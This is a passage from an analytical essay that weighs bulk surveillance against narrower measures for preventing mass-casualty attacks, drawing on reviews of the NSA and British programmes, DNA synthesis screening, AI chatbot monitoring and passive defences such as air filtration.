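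Officers then have to follow up each flag. If a first check takes ten hours, 60,000 checks take 600,000 hours, or a year's work for about 375 officers. A rich country could afford that. Full investigations of 1,000 hours each would occupy 37,500 officers for a year, several times the staff of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service.

In practice, officers would investigate in stages. If the first check cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people and kept 90 per cent of the plotters, the list would shrink to about 600 innocent people and 53 plotters, or one plotter in every twelve names. This is a good answer to the claim that false alarms make mass screening useless. However, the check has to draw on new information, because an officer who looks at the same odd purchases that triggered the software will tend to repeat its mistakes.

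The ratio of false alarms to real plots is much worse when software screens events rather than people. In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, Schneier imagines a system that searches a trillion emails, calls and purchases for ten real plots. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would raise a billion false alarms for each plot.

Banks use similar software successfully against card fraud. Schneier (2007), in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, explains that a false alarm at a bank leads only to a phone call to the cardholder, whereas terrorist attacks are so rare that false alarms would overwhelm even a very accurate system. Banks also see enough confirmed fraud to learn what it looks like. The Intercept's *The White House Asked Social Media Companies to Look for Terrorists* (2016) points out that no good statistical database exists of people charged with terrorism offences.

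### What a larger harm changes

Suppose each false alarm costs $10,000 in police time and distress. The 60,000 false alarms then cost $600 million, or about $10 million for each plotter the system finds. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, as in earlier examples, following up the alarms breaks even when each plotter found would otherwise have killed one person. If each would have killed 1,000 people, the benefit is 1,000 times the cost, so many more false alarms would be tolerable.

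The size of the threatened harm does not make a flag more likely to be right. A flagged person is almost certainly innocent, whether the plotters have rifles or a virus. The size of the harm might justify a short, discreet check on all 60,000 people, but detaining them would mean locking up a thousand innocent people for every plotter. That is ten times the ratio that Bostrom expected a frightened public to accept.

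People who want to kill a billion others are probably also much rarer than ordinary terrorists. If the country contained one such person instead of 60 plotters, the software would still flag 60,000 innocent people. To restore the ratio of one correct flag in a thousand, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to one in 60,000. Searches for the attackers whose threat makes false alarms easiest to accept are therefore likely to produce the most false alarms for each attacker found.

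### How well real systems perform

The example's error rates are optimistic. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes leaked slides about software that the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried on the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan, scoring each person on 80 variables to look for terrorist couriers. The software could cut false alarms to 0.18 per cent only by missing half the couriers, and it would still wrongly flag about 99,000 people. With the same error rates, the software in the example would find 30 plotters and flag 108,000 innocent people, or 3,600 for each plotter found.

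The slides may date from 2011 or 2012, and software has improved a great deal since then. A system that interprets what people write should make fewer mistakes than one that only counts calls and movements. But agencies have published very little about how well their newer AI systems detect threats.

Even if an agency had excellent software, it would struggle to prove that the software works. It can measure false alarms by running the software on ordinary people, but it needs known plotters to measure misses. If the software caught all of 60 known plotters, that would show only that its miss rate is probably below 5 per cent, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. Nobody has 60 known makers of pandemic viruses to test on. Testers can invent cases, but these show only whether the software finds the plots the testers thought of.

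Plotters can also adapt. Once they learn which behaviour attracts attention, the more careful ones stop doing it. Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, reviews the literature on predicting terrorism and describes "recursive" problems of this kind, as well as practical and statistical ones.

### When one success is enough

Stopping most attacks may not be enough if a single success would be catastrophic. The software in the example catches any one plotter with 99 per cent probability, but the chance that it catches all 60 is only about 55 per cent. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of stopping them all is

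0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

and if the system stops each attempt with 99.9 per cent reliability, it is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90 per cent

| Reliability against each attempt | Chance of stopping all of 10 | Chance of stopping all of 100 | Chance of stopping all of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent | 1 in 38,000 | Practically zero |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent | 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
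| 99.99 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts requires a tenfold cut in the miss rate to keep the same overall protection. An agency can usually cut misses by flagging people on weaker signs, but that produces more false alarms.

The table overstates the risk in one respect, because many attempts would fail even if the police did nothing. If only one attempt in ten would otherwise succeed, a system with 99 per cent reliability has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100 attempts without a disaster.

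Real attempts are also rarely independent. If software cannot read a particular messaging service, it may miss everyone who plots there and catch everyone else. When misses cluster like this, the chance of missing none is higher than the table shows. But attackers learn from each other's arrests, so a system that stops the first ten attempts may do worse against the next ten.

Surveillance that stops only some attempts lowers the risk and delays the disaster, but it doesn't remove the danger. Suppose someone makes an attempt every ten years, and each succeeds unless the state stops it.

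| Share of attempts stopped | Average wait for the first disaster | Chance of a disaster within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | Certain |
| Half | 20 years | 97 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 100 years | 41 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1,000 years | 5 per cent |

When attempts are frequent, stopping half of them doubles the average wait for a disaster but hardly changes the chance of one within 50 years. Stopping half halves the risk, as several earlier examples assumed, only when attempts are so rare that a second one is unlikely. The main benefit of partial surveillance against frequent attempts is therefore extra time to prepare. Ten more years could be extremely valuable if scientists used them to develop a vaccine or a better air filter, but much less valuable if nobody used them.

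This arithmetic is also a problem for Bostrom's Panopticon. If hundreds of people tried to use an easily made weapon, even a system that watched everybody would need to miss fewer than one attacker in a thousand to be likely to stop them all.

### The American phone records programme

The best-documented test of a bulk power is the NSA's collection of domestic phone records. It began under presidential orders in late 2001 and continued from 2006 under court orders based on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Certain phone companies handed over nearly all their records of who called whom, when and for how long, but not the content of the calls. The agency kept the records for five years. Analysts could start a search only from a number they had reason to link to terrorism, and could then follow its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts.

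After the Snowden disclosures, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counter-terrorism successes to which this programme or Section 702 had contributed. Twelve involved the phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined all twelve and asked whether more targeted methods would have produced the same result. PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) sorts them by the kind of help the records gave, and some cases fall into more than one group:

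| What the records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Showed that a foreign plot had no American connection | 5 |
| Helped investigators decide quickly which leads were urgent | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Uncovered or disrupted a plot | 0 |

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome. The single unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab and was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, and his number had already come up in other inquiries.

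The NSA discovered the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway by monitoring the emails of a known al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. Its bulk phone records later supplied one previously unknown number for a conspirator whom the FBI had already identified. Even so, officials often cited the plot to defend bulk collection of phone records.

Some officials also argued that the programme could have prevented the September 2001 attacks, because one of the hijackers had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The board replied that the NSA already knew the Yemeni number, so the government could have asked phone companies for records of calls to it. The CIA knew the hijacker had a US visa but did not put him on a watchlist.

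The programme probably passes the suitability step, since it helped a little. It does much worse on necessity, because in nearly every case investigators either had the information already or could have got it by asking about particular numbers.

Rachel Brand, a board member who dissented, thought this record was too little evidence to judge the programme's future value. She argued that fast access to old records might matter only when the next large plot came. The majority replied that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square. That reply is strong for ordinary terrorism, but Brand has a point about catastrophic threats, because seven years without a success can't show that a system would be useless in a once-in-a-century emergency. Still, her argument would support keeping almost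 any database, so a government should at least have to describe the emergency and explain how the records would help.

Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with one that left the records with the phone companies until the NSA asked for them. Even so, the agency received 434 million records in 2018, covering more than 19 million phone numbers, according to PCLOB. In about four years, the new programme contributed to 15 intelligence reports, two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. One of the two led agents to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail*). The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 over compliance problems.

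### How terrorism investigations begin

In *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a report from the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014) used court records and news reports to work out how the investigations of 225 people began. The United States had charged these people with terrorism-related crimes inspired by al-Qaeda since September 2001, or they had died before prosecutors could charge them.

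| How the investigation began | Share of the 225 people |
|---|---|
| Tip from family or community | 17.8 per cent |
| Informant | 16.0 per cent |
| Report of suspicious activity by someone else | 8.4 per cent |
| Other intelligence, for example from the CIA or FBI | 8.0 per cent |
| Routine police work | 5.3 per cent |
| Section 702 surveillance | 4.4 per cent |
| The suspect publicised his own extremism | 4.0 per cent |
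| Bulk phone records | 1.8 per cent at most |
| NSA surveillance under an unknown power | 1.3 per cent |
| No prevention before a violent incident | 5.3 per cent |
| Unclear | 27.6 per cent |

The 1.8 per cent attributed to phone records represents four people, Moalin and his three co-defendants. The FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before tapping Moalin's phone, which casts doubt on the claim that the programme's great advantage was speed.

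Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, objects that American criminal cases are a poor measure of the NSA's work, because the agency mostly watches foreigners abroad and its best operations may never lead to an American prosecution. He also points out that information can be vital after an investigation has begun, such as by showing whether a bomber has accomplices still at large. He adds that 24 of the 105 incidents happened before the phone records programme gained its legal basis in 2006.

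These objections seriously weaken the study as a test of the NSA's overall value, and of Section 702's value in particular. They matter less for the domestic phone records, whose purpose was to find terrorists' contacts inside the United States. The study is good evidence that people close to a plotter are a major source of warnings. Its largest weakness is that the origin of more than a quarter of the cases is unclear. Bergen and his co-authors doubt that the government was hiding major successes when it badly needed them to defend the programmes.

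### Anderson's review of British bulk powers

*Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), by the British lawyer David Anderson, reached a much more favourable conclusion. Anderson was then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, and Parliament was debating the bill that became the Investigatory Powers Act. He and three security-cleared colleagues studied about 60 cases, read the agencies' internal documents and questioned some 85 officials. They asked whether each power had made a "significant contribution" to identifying a threat, understanding it or acting on it, and whether another method would have worked as well.

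Anderson found a proven operational case for three of the four powers: bulk interception, bulk collection of communications data, and the holding of large personal datasets. The agencies had never used the fourth, bulk hacking, but he thought there was a distinct case for it too. Just under half of reporting by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, relied on bulk interception.

In one case, analysts used bulk interception to sort through some 1,600 leads after terrorist attacks in France. In another, they found hostages in Afghanistan within 72 hours of their kidnapping, then learned from intercepted messages that the hostages were in immediate danger. In the most relevant case, analysts discovered an Islamist extremist cell from patterns of behaviour. Anderson concluded that they would not have found its members otherwise, and that the operation averted a real threat of a mass-casualty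 attack.

Anderson's review provides the best public evidence that bulk data can reveal unknown attackers. Readers have to take much of it on trust, because the agencies chose the cases and he could not publish the details. Because a few successes prove little, Anderson also asked for records of failure. He found that the agencies had made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception failed, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from his review.

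Liberty (2016), a British civil liberties group, cautiously welcomed the review. It had argued that targeted methods, such as checking a suspect's bank records for the purchase of a new phone, would have worked in several of the published cases. Anderson replied that this would be far slower and might not identify the phone. He did not decide whether the powers were proportionate, because the government had left that to Parliament.

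### Why the reviews disagree

The reviews disagree partly because they defined success differently. The American board looked mainly for cases in which phone records had changed an outcome, while Anderson counted any significant contribution. A record that confirmed a suspicion slightly sooner might therefore count for Anderson but not for the board. The different definitions can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because the American board would also have counted the case of the extremist cell as a success.

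The powers were also very different. Anderson accepted the board's finding but argued that it did not apply to Britain. The American programme covered only phone calls, and officials had reportedly said that by 2014 it captured less than 30 per cent of the country's call data. The NSA used about 300 numbers as starting points for its searches in 2012. British agencies could also collect location data and records of emails and texts, and MI5 alone made 20,042 applications to use such data in 2015. These differences suggest that the American programme may have failed partly because it collected too little, which is a difficulty for critics of bulk collection.

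British interception also mainly targeted people abroad, whose phone companies may refuse to help or respond too late. The FBI could demand records from an American company, so bulk collection added less. Anderson noted that the same American board had praised Section 702, which resembles one British interception method.

Most of the British successes began with a lead, such as a name, a number or an attack that had just happened. A lead greatly reduces the base-rate problem because it shortens the list of people to search. If two of the 1,600 leads after the French attacks had concerned real attackers, the software in the earlier example would probably have flagged both of them and only one or two innocent people. About half of its flags could then be right, compared with one in a thousand when it scans a whole country. The evidence for searching bulk data from a lead is therefore much better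 than the evidence for scanning everybody without one.

### What secrecy and deterrence hide

An agency may keep quiet about an attack it stopped in order to protect its methods, but it may also keep quiet about a failure or about thousands of hours spent on innocent people. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that the hidden record is better than the public one. The American list of 54 successes shows why. President Obama said the programmes had averted at least 50 threats, but when the board read the files, it found almost no support for the claims about phone records.

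Deterrence is even harder to measure. If surveillance persuades somebody not to start a plot, no investigation begins, so none of the three reviews could count the case. Fear of interception can also force plotters to meet in person, which slows them down but makes them harder to monitor. However, a programme can deter people only if they know or suspect it exists. The American phone records programme was secret until June 2013, so it probably deterred few people before then. Bostrom also points out that deterrence does not work on people who are willing to die.

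### From terrorist networks to a lone biological attacker

Almost all this evidence concerns people who talked to other people. Phone records revealed Moalin because he was in contact with al-Shabaab. Someone working alone on a virus might never contact a known extremist. The history of biological attacks is short, but two cases show how different detection can be.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with thousands of members, its own laboratories and plenty of money, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained of a foul smell, but the cult turned away the officials who came to the building. Nobody became ill, because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. It then turned to sarin, a nerve gas, and killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. Police initially suspected a local man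 who had reported the attack. Later that year they found traces of sarin near the cult's compound, but they had not yet raided it by March 1995, when members released the gas on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people.

Bulk surveillance would probably have revealed a lot about Aum, which bought chemicals and equipment in large quantities and involved many people in its plans. But the police already had strong clues and were slow to act on them, partly because they were wary of interfering with a religious group, and more data would not have made them less wary.

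The anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill, are closer to the case of a lone attacker. The FBI spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, a scientist it later cleared, and the government paid him millions of dollars. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a scientific panel found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

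If the FBI was right, software that monitored the whole population would have had very little evidence to detect. Ivins had no accomplices to call, and handling anthrax was his job. Investigators later noticed that he had worked unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night before the letters were sent, but many scientists work late. As in many of the New America cases, the clearest warning came from a person rather than a database. A counsellor said afterwards that Ivins had told her in 2000 about a plan to poison a young woman, and that the police had said they could do nothing without the woman's name.

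A future attacker may have less training than Ivins. If AI helps untrained people make viruses, some of them will ask careless questions and order odd supplies, and software may detect this. But they will also be harder to pick out from the millions of students and curious people who do similar things. Searching a smaller group produces far fewer false alarms. In the anthrax case, investigators eventually made progress by tracing the spores to a single flask, to which more than a hundred people had access. If only 60,000 people in the country had the skills and materials to make a dangerous virus, the software in the first example would flag about 60 innocent people instead of 60,000.

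## Whether narrower measures can prevent the same harm

Officials can narrow the group of possible attackers further by checking people only when they try to obtain something dangerous. Someone who wants to make a virus will probably need DNA, a laboratory or expert advice, and a check at one of those points leaves everyone else alone. Universal surveillance fails the necessity step of the proportionality test if a less intrusive measure would work equally well. No single access check would, so universal surveillance should be compared with several checks together, plus defences that limit the damage when an attacker gets through.

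### Screening DNA orders

Biologists have bought made-to-order DNA for decades. A customer sends a company a sequence, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. When a company screens an order, software compares it with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Staff also check that the customer is genuine and, if the software finds a match, ask what the DNA is for. Screening affects people who order DNA, most of them scientists, and collects little beyond their identity and what they ordered.

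Until recently the United States relied mostly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, records in *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* that the president ordered agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, explains the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who takes federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that an approved screener has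 not authorised. Violators can lose federal funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years.

The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that do. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for something similar, and its supporters include both the heads of major AI companies and AI sceptics.

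| Place | Whose orders suppliers must screen | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Orders from federally funded researchers | Policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Nobody's by law, though official guidance asks suppliers to screen | Guidance from October 2024, apparently still voluntary |
| European Union | Under a proposed Biotech Act, orders for biotechnology products of concern | Commission proposal of December 2025, apparently not yet law |

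*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules might lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, even without a treaty, to keep access to the American market.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, describes experts' doubts about the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but thinks a determined attacker could still find ways around it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it applies only to new benchtop machines, not the many that laboratories already own, and that scientists have other ways to alter a pathogen. The standards agency NIST must also do most of the work without a guaranteed budget.

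*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to suppliers that screen, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would face a 72 per cent chance of detection (0.8 × 0.9), but one who knew which suppliers did not screen would face none. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies that leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That is sensible, but it makes it harder for the public to check that screening works.

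AI has created a further weakness in screening software, which mostly looks for resemblance to known threats. AI tools can design proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that several screening tools missed many such designs. After the developers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another response, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. A watermark can help only if the attacker's design tool adds one.

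### Vetting laboratory staff

Some attackers would not need to order DNA because they already work with the pathogen. In the United States, people must pass an FBI check against criminal, immigration and terrorism records before they can have access to certain listed pathogens and toxins. British police can ask a laboratory for the names of people with access to dangerous pathogens, and the Home Secretary can order the laboratory to exclude someone.

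Vetting intrudes more on each person than DNA screening does, especially when it extends to medical history. But it affects a small group who know about it and accept it as a condition of unusual work. Vetting also more easily satisfies Macnish's requirement to discriminate between people who have given grounds for suspicion and people who have not. Laboratory staff have given no such grounds, but they have chosen to handle something that could kill many people.

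Better vetting might have prevented the anthrax letters without any surveillance of the public, if the FBI was right that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a trusted government scientist. A panel of behavioural experts later concluded that Ivins's psychiatric history should have disqualified him from working with anthrax, and much of that history was in records the army could have obtained. Background checks work less well on people without a bad record.

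Vetting does not cover people outside registered laboratories, who are the main worry if AI makes the work easier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the whole American biosecurity system is structurally unable to detect certain kinds of threat because its tools have not kept up with technology.

### Monitoring large-scale computing

Governments could also monitor the computers that companies use to train the most capable AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips are easier to check than data and algorithms, which can be copied easily. Chips are physical objects, and a few companies design and make nearly all the advanced ones. A rule limited to high-end data centre chips, which were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023,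 would not affect ordinary phones and laptops.

A chip could keep a secure count of the calculations it performs, letting a developer prove how much computing a training run used without revealing the data or the model. Another design would stop a chip from working without a valid licence. Timing a chip's reply to a coded signal from a known location could also help to prove where the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. None of these designs requires reading what AI users write.

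O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use careless designs for surveillance, and that an owner with enough resources might tamper with the chips. A bigger limitation for biological threats is that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor measure of what it can do. The United States once required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only about a ninth as many two years later. Specialised biological models can also be much smaller than general ones. Compute monitoring is therefore better at identifying who might build a powerful general model than at finding someone who misuses an existing one.

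### How AI companies scan conversations

The company that runs a chatbot can see requests for dangerous help. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave, and flag possible rule violations. These systems include classifiers (software trained to sort content into categories), AI models that reason about a conversation, and lists of forbidden material. Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to investigators. If a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, OpenAI tells the police.

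Refusing a request is a narrower measure than reporting the person who made it. When a model declines to explain how to make a virus, it restricts access to the information, and nobody needs to keep a record or identify the user. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons can block an answer in this way. Reporting requires the company to identify the user, judge their intentions and give their words to the state. Under a necessity test, a company should therefore refuse first and report only when refusal is not enough, such as when the user seems to be planning an attack and could get the same help elsewhere.

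Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, described users' anger after OpenAI disclosed in a 2025 blog post that it scanned conversations and might contact the police. A few months later, critics accused the company of reporting too little.

On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people, five of them students, in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia. OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Staff reviewed the account and the company banned the user but did not tell the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the attacker's name.

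By the time of the letter, OpenAI no longer expected users to mention a target, a method and a time before it would consider an attack imminent, and O'Leary wrote that it would now report the account. The change moves OpenAI's rule away from the German standard of a present danger and closer to that of an identifiable danger, where the details of an attack may still be unknown. The looser rule will probably catch more attackers and more people who are only fantasising.

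*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for that number. If it had 500 million users, 200 reports in three months would be one for every 2.5 million users. That is very selective, but outsiders can't tell how many of the 200 reports concerned dangerous users or how many dangerous users the company missed. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI will publish a safety report in 2027 and is cutting practical information about weapons for users under 18.

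### Courts and legislators respond

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026. The main claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist may have a duty to protect someone a patient threatens (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested these allegations or applied such a duty to an AI company. OpenAI has also refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

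Bill C-34, introduced in Canada's Parliament in June, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require them to have procedures for cases involving suicide, self-harm or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general also wants the Criminal Code to make people answerable for what AI does (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

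If companies can be sued for staying silent but not for a mistaken report, they will have a reason to report more people. A company with 500 million users that wrongly reported one in 100,000 would send the police to 5,000 innocent people. A law that imposes a duty to warn should therefore specify how strong the evidence must be and require companies to publish how often their reports are mistaken.

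### Is this bulk surveillance?

A company that scans the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, most of whom are suspected of nothing, is in that sense conducting bulk surveillance. The process resembles the stages of cable interception that the Strasbourg court described, since software searches everything and people read the matches. It may be more revealing than collecting phone records, which show only who called whom, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and fears.

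The best reply is that users choose the service and know, or could know, that the company scans what they write. The company also has to process a message to answer it, and the company can't arrest anyone. OpenAI (2025) says in its policy on government requests that it gives user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

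This reply is fairly strong while people can easily use another service with different rules. It becomes weaker as AI becomes hard to avoid at work or school. It fails if the state makes every company scan, because consent would then mean little and the state would have gained the power to search private conversations by using companies as its agents. American law makes a similar distinction for images of child sexual abuse. Companies must report the images they find, but federal reporting law does not require them to search. If the government compels a search, courts can treat it as the government's own, in which case the Fourth Amendment applies.

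It therefore seems right to describe the scanning as bulk surveillance by a private company, and to apply the full proportionality test once the law requires the scanning. Scanning only for help with mass-casualty weapons would pass that test much more easily than scanning for everything that might interest the police.

### Checking a list without revealing it

The intrusion also depends on who sees the data. Andrew Trask and colleagues use the term "structured transparency" for designs that reveal only the information needed, and only to people entitled to it. For example, customers who order DNA may not want outsiders to see a valuable sequence, and publishing the full list of dangerous sequences used to screen orders could help an attacker. The non-profit SecureDNA compares orders with the list while keeping both hidden.

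A simplified version with small numbers shows how this is possible. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. Software turns each DNA fragment into a number. Suppose a dangerous fragment becomes 3.
2. A key-holder has a secret key, 7. It calculates 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 2, and puts 2 on the protected list.
3. A DNA company receives an order containing the same fragment. It picks a random number, 5, calculates 3⁵ = 243, and sends the remainder, 13, to the key-holder.
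4. The key-holder raises 13 to the power of its key, 7, and sends back the remainder, 9.
5. The company removes its random number by raising 9 to the power of 9. The remainder is 2, which matches the list.

A harmless fragment that became 4 would end up as 8 and match nothing on the list. The key-holder sees only the 13, which could have come from a different fragment with a different random number. The company sees the 2 on the list but cannot recover the fragment without the key. Anyone could break this toy version by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers far too large for that. They can also divide the key among several organisations so that none holds all of it.

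The design finds only exact matches, so the list must include close variants of each dangerous sequence. A customer could try to discover the list by testing one fragment after another, so the service has to limit suspicious queries. Somebody must also check that the list contains only dangerous sequences. When Apple proposed in 2021 to compare users' photos with a hidden list of child abuse images, critics objected that governments could make Apple add political images. Apple later dropped the plan. A secret list of viruses is less open to that kind of abuse, because few of the people a government might target for their politics order DNA.

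### The contact-tracing app in England and Wales

The coronavirus pandemic provides better evidence on a similar design. The NHS COVID-19 app launched across England and Wales in September 2020. Phones used Bluetooth to exchange random codes that changed every few minutes. If a user tested positive and agreed, the app uploaded that phone's codes. Other phones downloaded them, compared them with the codes they had received, and warned their owners of any risky contact. Each phone did the matching itself, so there was no central record of who had met whom for police to request. Singapore's police, by contrast, could obtain contact data from TraceTogether.

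Chris Wymant and colleagues (2021) estimated the app's effect during its first three months in two ways, by modelling how infections spread and how people respond to warnings, and by comparing areas with similar populations but different numbers of users. Michelle Kendall and colleagues (2023) later applied the modelling method to the app's first year.

| Estimate | Period | Cases averted | Deaths averted |
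|---|---|---|---|
| Wymant and colleagues, model | September to December 2020 | 284,000 | About 4,200 |
| Wymant and colleagues, comparison of areas | September to December 2020 | 594,000 | About 8,700 |
| Kendall and colleagues, model | September 2020 to September 2021 | About 1 million | About 9,600 |

The estimate is highly uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 4,600 to 13,000 deaths averted in the first year. Areas with more users may also have differed in ways the comparison missed, such as how carefully people followed other rules. But even the low figure is a considerable benefit for a voluntary app. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, 9,600 deaths averted are worth $96 billion, or about $1,600 for each of the 60 million people in England and Wales.

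The app shows that a design can sometimes protect both privacy and life. One drawback was that epidemiologists could not use a central database to study how the virus spread. The app is also only partly relevant to finding attackers, because it relies on people sharing a code voluntarily. Someone who has caught a virus will usually do that to protect friends and family, but someone making a virus will not.

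### Defences that watch nobody

Other measures reduce the harm from an attack without anyone having to find the attacker. They also work against natural pandemics and laboratory accidents.

Laboratories can look for genetic traces of pathogens in sewage, where one sample combines waste from thousands of people and normally identifies none of them. A sample from a single building can reveal much more about individuals. Sewage testing is most useful when it detects an outbreak early. If cases double every three days, detecting a virus when one person in 10,000 has it, instead of one in 1,000, gives about ten more days to respond.

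Cleaner indoor air slows many viruses whether or not anybody knows they are there. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If air filters halve transmission and masks cut the remainder by 40 per cent, the number becomes

3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

Each group of cases then produces a smaller one, and the outbreak dies out. Filters work less well against diseases that spread mainly by touch or sex, and a more contagious virus would need stronger measures.

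Vaccines can protect people for much longer, but they take time. Britain authorised the first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. An international effort aims to shorten this to 100 days. Even then, factories would have to make billions of doses, and people would have to accept them.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats prevention, detection and response as parts of one strategy. Gronvall likewise considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation. Lack of funding is the main obstacle to most of these defences. They require tax money and years of maintenance, but almost no loss of privacy.

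### How the measures work together

Suppose DNA screening stops half of all attempts, safeguards on AI models stop half of the rest, and filters, vaccines and early warning prevent 80 per cent of the deaths from attacks that still happen. The remaining expected harm is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5 per cent

of what it would have been. A surveillance system that stopped 90 per cent of attempts but came with no other measures would leave 10 per cent. With these invented figures, the narrower package is both more effective and less intrusive, so universal surveillance fails the necessity step.

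The result depends on the two checks stopping different attempts. If both stop the same careless half of attempts, the package leaves 10 per cent, no better than surveillance. This is quite likely if the people who can get round one check are also good at getting round the other. In the forecasts described earlier, experts thought that protected AI models and compulsory DNA screening together would cut the risk of a large man-made epidemic by about two-thirds.

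A government could also add universal surveillance to the package. If the package leaves 5 per cent of the original harm and surveillance stops 90 per cent of the remaining attempts, 0.5 per cent is left. On the strict reading of necessity, the package alone is therefore not an equally effective alternative. But surveillance now removes only 4.5 per cent of the original harm, compared with 90 per cent without the package, so the intrusion it can justify on the expected-harm view is 20 times smaller. Even someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning has a strong reason to build the narrower measures first.

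### When narrower measures fall short

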